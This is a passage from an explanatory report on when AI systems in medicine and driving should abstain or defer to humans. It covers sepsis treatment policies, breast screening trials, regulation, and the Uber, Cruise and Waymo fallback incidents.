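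The people who review abstentions also have limited time. Suppose a policy handles 100 cases an hour, and one reviewer can deal with an average of 12 referrals an hour. If referrals arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from referral to completed review at 1/(12 − *r*) hours, where *r* is the number of referrals per hour. With an abstention rate of 6%, that is 10 minutes. At 9% it is 20 minutes, at 11% an hour, and from 12% the queue grows without limit. A more cautious threshold can therefore make every referred patient less safe. In a study of Pennsylvania hospitals, Aiken and colleagues (2002) found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death after surgery, though the study was not an experiment.

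Skills can also decline when people leave most cases to a machine. The evidence comes from several fields:

- **Medicine.** Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed.
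- **Aviation.** Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. Their manual control was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures.
- **Education.** In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them an AI chatbot for mathematics practice. They did better while they had it, but 17% worse than the other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

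The results come from students, so they apply more to trainees than to experts. Trainees may be the bigger worry for a hospital, because they will be handling the referrals in ten years.

A reviewer's past accuracy is also a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a policy refers to them. Suppose a doctor is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and 80% of cases are easy. The doctor's overall accuracy is 89%, but if the policy decides the easy cases itself, the doctor will be right in only 65% of the rest. The mix of cases can also affect reviewers' attention. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A system that refers many harmless cases for every dangerous one could similarly lead its reviewers to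 miss more of the dangerous ones.

How the system hands over a case also matters. Bondi and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for animals in wildlife photographs that an AI model had declined to judge. People were more accurate when they knew the model had declined but didn't see its guess. A hospital could present cases this way at almost no cost, though someone would have to check whether the result holds for doctors.

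### Waiting for safer cars

Refusing to deploy automated cars leaves the driving to humans, whose crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) simulated 500 possible futures and compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of these futures, early release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

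Self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers save few lives while they are rare. If they drove 10% of all miles, deaths would fall by about 1%, or 400 a year. The large totals of lives saved come from releasing the cars earlier, because they then spread sooner and may improve faster with experience on the road. Those totals therefore depend on the public continuing to accept the cars after their first fatal crashes. If an early crash led to a long ban, releasing the cars when they were only 10% safer could cause more deaths than it prevented.

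As a forecast, the study is out of date. In it, automated cars enter the market around 2020 and then spread widely, but driverless vehicles still account for a tiny share of traffic. By September 2025 Waymo, the largest US operator, had reported a total of 127 million miles without a human driver, about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. Regulators also never faced the choice between 10% and 90%. Companies introduced driverless taxis in a few cities and expanded from there.

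Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads, which suggests that its cars are well past the 10% mark where they operate. Deaths are harder to judge because, at the national average, human drivers would cause only one or two in 127 million miles. The argument still holds, since delay leads to more deaths whenever the cars are safer than the people they replace. But it doesn't settle what to do when a manufacturer can't yet show that its cars are safer. An automated car can also create risks when it abstains, for example by stopping in traffic.

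### Between refusal and release

A hospital that isn't ready to deploy a policy for everyone can take smaller steps.

| Step | What changes for patients | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing | How often the policy disagrees with doctors, abstains or breaks down |
| Restricted release | Some are treated under the policy | How those patients do |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who is treated under the policy | The policy's average effect on patients like those in the trial |

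In silent running, the policy makes recommendations that nobody sees or follows. This can reveal missing data, software faults and absurd doses before they do harm, but it can't show that the policy is better than the doctors, however long it lasts. If the policy agrees with the doctors on 70% of patients, any difference in results must come from the other 30%, and silent running shows only how those patients do under the doctors' choice.

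Restricted release provides the missing outcomes and limits the damage. If the hospital in the first table tries its policy on 100 patients and the policy fails, it will lose about ten recoveries, instead of the 100 it would lose for every 1,000 patients under full release. If the 100 patients are chosen at random, their results are enough to distinguish a recovery rate of 80% from one of 50%. If the hospital goes ahead only when at least 65 recover, it will make the wrong decision less than once in 500 times. Detecting smaller differences would require many more patients.

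Drug regulators already use steps between approval and refusal. In *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues analyse approvals that depend on later confirmation. They find that when a drug's expected benefit is low, it can be best to approve it at first for only part of the market. Manski suggests that the FDA permit limited sales of a new drug during trials and adjust the limit as evidence accumulates. He would also make the trials longer, because short ones often measure a substitute such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Trials are also limited because their participants are volunteers, some drop out, and in many trials, unlike in ordinary medical practice, neither patients nor doctors know who gets which treatment.

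The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that, for other safety-critical uses of machine learning, manufacturers show that their systems are safe enough before broad use, and that groups planning to deploy one undergo a review like the one ethics boards give research on people. The report also describes regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under supervision before releasing it to the public. Singapore and the European Union have begun to use them.

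A small release limits harm only if a single failure can't cause serious harm. One badly controlled chemical plant can injure a whole town, and a single automated car can hit people who never agreed to take part in a test. In such settings, more of the evidence that a policy is safe has to come from simulation and silent running before its first real use.

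## What does the evidence from medicine show?

The evidence is weakest for learned policies that choose treatments and strongest for AI that helps read scans. Researchers have studied learned treatment policies most closely in sepsis, where nearly everything known about them comes from old records and simulations. In breast screening, a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women has tested a way of dividing the work between AI and radiologists.

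### The AI Clinician

Sepsis occurs when the body damages its own organs in responding to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to find a better policy and called the result the AI Clinician.

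The researchers started with the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. An algorithm used 48 variables to sort the patients' condition at each step into 750 groups, or states. In each state, the policy could choose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses, giving 25 combinations. Survival for 90 days added 100 points to the score, and death subtracted 100. The researchers calculated which treatment led to the highest expected score, based on how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. They ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

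Komorowski and colleagues repeated this 500 times with different groupings of the patients. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on held-out patients and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

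A value of 84.5 implies that almost no patients would die under the new policy. The method discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a patient who survives all 18 steps scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84.3. At the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died before discharge, so the clinicians should score about (83.6% − 16.4%) × 84.3, or 57, which agrees with the published figure. Even if records averaged only 14 steps, a value of 84.5 would imply a death rate below 2%.

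Better doses of two common treatments are very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis. More plausibly, the estimate depends on few patients, most of whom survived, as in the earlier example of a ten-step treatment. To avoid weights of zero, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy would give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and otherwise one of the 24 others. But a single treatment that differs from the recommended one still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than the recommended one would, if doctors chose the two equally often.

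The researchers also found that patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones died least often, and that mortality rose as the gap grew in either direction. This pattern could arise even if the recommendations were useless, so it may not be independent support for them. A large gap is possible only if the doctor or the policy chose a high dose, and both tend to choose high doses for very sick patients.

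One of the study's exclusions may have added bias. The researchers left out patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when their data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. They did this because doctors often stop treatment they think is futile. But patients who stopped the drugs and survived stayed in the data, which makes stopping look safer than it was.

### The critics and the reply

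In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the original study's 500 models. They blamed the evaluation method. Under that method, deaths despite treatment barely count against a policy that would have withheld it.

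They also built their own version of the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, this version recommended no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg.

Jeter and colleagues also objected that the original system might learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. These drugs work almost immediately, but the system uses only four-hour summaries. Suppose a patient's hourly pressures are 80, 45, 80 and 80 mm Hg, and a doctor starts a vasopressor when the pressure falls to 45. The average is 71, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor and recovered. They described this as a risk of the design and did not show that the original system had learned to do it.

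Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also made several specific points:

- Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, so one patient's recommendations said nothing about the original system.
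- The no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluated it only on patients who had needed no drugs. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so it could not owe its score to the same effect.
- Trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term measurements sometimes reduce long-term survival. This was why they rewarded only survival.
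- Four-hour steps were coarse, but they were a compromise between detail and the amount of data available.

The reply is convincing about the single patient but not about the estimated value. If the method can rank withholding treatment above giving it because it counts mainly healthy patients, its other rankings also need an independent check. The AI Clinician recommends more drugs, which rules out one form of this bias, but its estimated value could still be too high if the method counts mostly patients who did well for other reasons.

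Komorowski and colleagues offered two more pieces of evidence. They used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients, and 22.47% of them died, compared with 22.5% in the data. But those simulated patients received the clinicians' treatment, so the test doesn't show that the model can predict what would happen under a different policy. The researchers also reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which means that 5% or fewer had received it in the other 237.

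### Four dangerous decisions

The developers later worked with safety engineers to check the AI Clinician for specific dangerous recommendations. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often clinicians had made each one in 984,269 recorded situations.

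| Dangerous decision | Situations where it could occur | Clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose despite adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

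Altogether, the clinicians made 21,489 dangerous decisions, and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the clinicians on three of the hazards, but the difference for withholding fluid from patients with low blood volume could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, chosen by trial and error. This reduced the number to 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

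These numbers measure how often a decision broke the experts' rules, not how often it harmed a patient. Clinicians were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and they may have had good reasons. The rules also depend on cutoffs on which there is no medical consensus.

The retrained policy would still make 88% as many dangerous decisions as the clinicians, because a penalty doesn't rule them out. All four hazards depend on recorded measurements, so the software could instead check each recommendation and return "ask the doctor" whenever the recommendation meets the definition of a hazard. This case-level abstention would block all 18,929 such recommendations. But doctors would then decide those cases, and the doctors in the records made dangerous decisions more often than the policy did.

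Festor and colleagues also estimated the policies' values at 99.5 for the original, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the clinicians. On the 2018 study's scale, these figures would mean that nearly every patient would survive under the original policy and only half under the clinicians. But only 19% of patients in the Boston records that study used had died within 90 days. The hazard counts are more informative than these values because anyone can check them by comparing a recommendation with the patient's measurements.

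### Can doctors catch bad advice?

The AI Clinician's developers want doctors to make the final decision, so its safety depends partly on whether doctors notice when the advice is wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025) tested this in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed doses, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their prescription. They then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

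The researchers had made up all the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which had extremely high or low doses. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation.

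Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations in a hospital are unsafe. At these rates, the doctors would stop about 17 of them and let three through, but they would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe ones. If the advice were better than the doctors' own judgement, some patients would miss out on a better treatment because of these rejections.

Doctors may miss more unsafe recommendations on real wards than they did in the simulation. A third of the simulated recommendations were unsafe, and people overlook more problems when problems are rare, as in the luggage experiment described earlier. The doctors in the simulation also had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the AI on patients, and faced extreme doses, which are the easiest errors to spot. But a real team can examine the patient and watch how the patient responds.

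Explanations didn't appear to help the doctors find errors. When the advice was unsafe, the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data looked more often at the AI screen, but no more often at the explanations or the patient's chart. When the nurse urged doctors to accept unsafe advice, two of the 38, both junior, changed their minds. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that relies on juniors as reviewers needs senior staff on call.

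AI advice also influences the person who is supposed to check it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a computer. Fluid doses differed by an average of 90 mL per hour between doctors who saw an AI suggestion and doctors who did not. Adding an explanation made no clear difference. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

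Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, used the AI Clinician to describe a dilemma. The system adds little if doctors work out the best treatment before looking at its advice, but if they accept the advice without working it out themselves, nobody has really checked it. The simulation suggests that review can still catch gross errors, especially if doctors record their own decision first. But even in that experiment, doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice, so an error that moves a dose from sensible to slightly harmful could easily go unnoticed.

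### No randomised trial by May 2026

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. In May 2026, eight years after the original publication, Nguyen and colleagues still described the absence of prospective randomised trials as a major barrier. Researchers did not yet have the evidence to say whether following such a system would save lives.

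Studies in other areas of medicine have gone further, but they were small or tested different kinds of systems. In China, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a reinforcement learning system to set insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood sugar fell, but the study had no control group, and blood sugar often improves in hospital anyway.

Advice can do harm even when doctors are free to ignore it. Festor and colleagues (2022) cite a trial of computer alerts about acute kidney injury, in which Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomised about 6,000 patients at six US hospitals. Overall, the alerts did not reduce the combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% without them. That difference comes from a subgroup and may be partly due to chance, but testing the alerts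 on old records could not have revealed it.

### When to start vasopressin

The 2025 vasopressin study described at the beginning has better support than the AI Clinician. Its rule covers only whether to start a second drug, and no longer applies once the drug has been started. Doctors' decisions therefore have fewer chances to differ from the rule than from the AI Clinician, which has 25 options at every step.

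Kalimouttou and colleagues developed the rule at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 others, in three separate databases. They compared hours when doctors followed the rule with hours when they didn't. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors followed the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Patients were also less likely to need dialysis or similar treatment, but no less likely to need a ventilator. Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever blood lactate exceeds a fixed level, were associated with more deaths than the doctors' usual practice.

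This external validation makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of the Californian data, because a rule that fitted only the quirks of those patients would probably have failed in Boston and Pennsylvania. The estimated reward was more convincing for the external patients than for the 628 Californian patients the researchers had set aside, where the confidence interval was too wide to show any advantage.

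Testing a rule in more hospitals doesn't remove confounding if doctors everywhere respond to the same unrecorded facts. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Early vasopressin may also be a sign of an attentive team that does many other things well.

To judge how strong such a hidden factor would have to be, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value. When deaths are common, as here, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81, or 0.9. We invert this to get 1.11, and the E-value is

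1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole result if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death 1.46-fold. A change of about 1.27-fold in each would make the confidence interval include no effect. Neither figure is very high for patients this ill, and several weaker factors could together have the same effect.

The researchers also tested for effects that should not exist, such as whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks. The odds ratio was 1.17 and its confidence interval included 1, so there was no clear sign of bias. But 1.17 is almost as far from 1 as the main result, so the check was too imprecise to be very reassuring.

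The result also depended on choices in the analysis. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave later rewards less weight, divided the records into two-hour steps, or gave every part of the reward equal weight. A real benefit to patients wouldn't depend on how their records are divided, though coarser steps could make it harder to detect.

Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. Such a trial would be fairly simple to design, since researchers could choose at random which patients' doctors receive the rule's advice. The rule cannot abstain, but a trial version could do so for patients unlike those in the records.

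### Passing a scan to a clinician

Abstention is easier to test when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it usually does in cancer screening. In 2023, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google published *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, which describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use an AI's reading of a scan or a clinician's.

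CoDoC learns from past cases at which AI confidence scores the clinician tends to be more reliable than the AI. For each case, it uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, but not the scan. If the AI is usually right when its score is very low or very high, but clinicians do better in between, CoDoC accepts the AI's result at those extreme scores and passes the other cases to a clinician. This is a practical form of the learning-to-defer methods described earlier.

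On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. However, these figures were calculated from clinicians' opinions on the full mix of scans, which are a poor guide to how well they would read only the scans CoDoC referred to them.

Some eye-screening systems already abstain, though for a simpler reason. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist's help, gives no diagnosis if the photograph is too poor. In the trial that led to its authorisation (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018), it gave a result for 96% of the patients with a reference diagnosis. It detected 87% of those with disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

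The decision rate can be much lower in an ordinary clinic. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for the same disease in Thailand, where nurses often took photographs in poor light. During the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist even though a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Rejecting the images protected patients from unreliable readings, but the trips took time and money, and a patient who couldn't travel might get no diagnosis.

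### Routing by risk is different from abstaining

Breast-screening programmes have tested AI on a much larger scale, but most of these systems sort scans by estimated cancer risk, not by how uncertain the AI is.

| AI's estimated chance of cancer | Routing by risk | Abstaining when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One radiologist reads the scan | AI decides that no further tests are needed |
| 50% | Two radiologists read the scan | AI abstains, and radiologists decide |
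| 99% | Two radiologists read the scan, with a warning | AI decides that the woman needs further tests |

Routing by risk gives the most human attention to women who probably have cancer, while abstention gives it to cases the AI might get wrong. The two methods prioritize the same cases only when the uncertain scans also have higher risk scores, which is often true in screening because most women have no cancer.

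Routing scans by the AI's risk score can fail when the AI makes a confident mistake. Suppose a clinic buys a new scanner that makes tumours look fainter, and the AI gives these images low risk scores. Fewer of them would then go to a second radiologist, just when the AI needs more supervision. A check for unfamiliar images might detect the change, but a confidence score alone might not.

The largest randomised trial of routing by risk is MASAI, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists also saw the AI's score and, on higher-scoring scans, its marks on suspicious areas.

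Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the standard group. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one, and reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

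The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, but it did not show that they fell. The share of cancers that screening detected rose from 74% to 81%, while radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die, and it tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, so other programmes can't assume the same results.

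In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that an AI can safely decide the low-risk cases alone. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from routing, because radiologists had the AI's scores and marks too.

A German study called PRAIM came closer to abstention. Its AI labelled scans as normal when it was confident and gave no label when it wasn't. It also showed a warning if a radiologist judged a scan normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) compared readings with and without this system in about 460,000 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back a similar share of women for further tests. The study did not randomly assign which scans were read with AI, so its comparison is weaker than MASAI's despite including far more women. Radiologists could also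 see the scans that the AI labelled normal, so the system still didn't make any decision alone.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the rules depend largely on a product's intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the reasons for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. FDA guidance also generally excludes software for urgent decisions from this exemption, because doctors may have no time to check the reasons. A system that recommends drug doses in septic shock would therefore probably count as a device.

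A device maker needs evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. This evidence doesn't always have to come from a randomised trial. Many AI devices reach the market because their makers show that the devices are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, so that each change the plan covers doesn't need a new authorisation.

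US device law has no general requirement for a human to review each AI decision. The FDA considers the human's role as part of each device's intended use. It authorised IDx-DR to give results without a specialist's review, but it has authorised many other imaging products only as aids for radiologists.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires makers to define a device's intended purpose and support it with clinical evidence. Software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest risk class if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess such software before it is sold.

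The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical AI that needs a third-party conformity assessment. Makers must manage risks, test accuracy and state the system's limits. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. The Act mentions the danger that these people will rely on the system too much.

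Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules instead of applying the AI Act's high-risk duties directly.

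Neither the FDA's general device rules nor the EU's two laws explicitly require medical AI to have an abstain function. A manufacturer may include one to control risk, and a regulator may expect one in a particular product, such as an eye-screening system that could receive blurred photographs. But a dosing system that gives a recommendation for every patient could satisfy the AI Act's oversight requirement if doctors can understand, override and stop it. In that case, the requirement protects patients from an unsafe recommendation only if a doctor notices the error, and in the 2025 simulation, doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations.

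## What does the evidence from transport show?

An automated car is usually moving when it abstains, so abstaining can itself be dangerous. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software suppressed braking. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while pulling over. In 2025, Waymo robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco because too many of them sent requests for help at once. In each case, the company's fallback design mattered at least as much as any error in a learned component.

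### How a vehicle abstains

An automated vehicle can abstain in four ways:

- **It stays inside its operational design domain.** This is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to work. A company can exclude snow or motorways, for example.
- **It hands control to a person in the car.** UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time.
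- **It asks remote staff.** They answer a question about the scene, and the car's software usually keeps doing the driving.
- **It seeks a minimal risk condition.** This is a stable stopped state, either in the lane or at the side of the road.

A moving car has no risk-free way to abstain. At 45 mph, it covers 20 metres every second. If it keeps its speed and direction, it may hit whatever caused the uncertainty, but if it brakes hard, the car behind may run into it. Stopping in the lane can block an ambulance, and pulling over takes the car through space that may contain a cyclist. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" need not have the lowest possible risk. The industry standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

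### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

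The car was on a mapped test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, so its operational design domain did not require it to stop. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The last column below gives the approximate constant braking that would have stopped the car in time, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances. It ignores the brakes' response time.

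| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 7 m/s² |
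| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8–9 m/s² |

Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the system switched several times between classifying a woman walking steadily across the road as a vehicle and as an unknown object. The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

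Until about four seconds before impact, ordinary braking would have been enough. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

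After that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limits that Uber had set. In such cases, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually, but not to brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², Uber's limit, from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. (This assumes full braking at once, which Uber's limit on sudden changes in braking would have prevented.)

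The operator was the main fallback, and her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up one second before it. The NTSB said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

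Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real benefit is less certain, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the braking system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed in the last two seconds.

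Misclassification is to be expected from a perception system, especially an unfinished one, but the rest of the design could have limited its effects. The repeated changes of class were a sign that the classification was unreliable, and the car could have slowed down in response without identifying the object correctly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's braking system switched on.

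### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise commissioned a legal review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. It published both, with parts of the technical analysis blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

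The woman landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had requested braking at that moment, but it did so about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver would probably also have hit her, because people need more than a second to react. Koopman objects that developers promote these cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. He adds that the car had detected the woman stopping in the next lane, in front of the approaching Nissan. Its software predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for how a collision would affect its own lane.

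The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again. Two errors led to this:

- **Wrong side.** The car's body hid most of the woman from the laser sensors, which could see only her raised leg. The software concluded that she had hit the side of the car. For a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop, but for this less severe type it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane.
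- **Wrong map.** The car was already in the outermost lane. Its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled, so the software didn't accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was interfering with a wheel, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

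The published reports don't distinguish the injuries caused by the first impact from those caused by the dragging, but a contractor photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it. The dragging would not have happened if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

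Better recognition of pedestrians alone would not have prevented the second movement. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so the intermittent classification no longer mattered. The software misjudged where the pedestrian was. The more basic flaw was that the car could move after hitting a possible person before anyone had checked. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

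A safer rule would be for the car to stay put after such an impact until a human has checked the scene. But a stopped car blocks the road, and Koopman notes that San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars caused trouble by waiting for a human. A power cut had darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation piled up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

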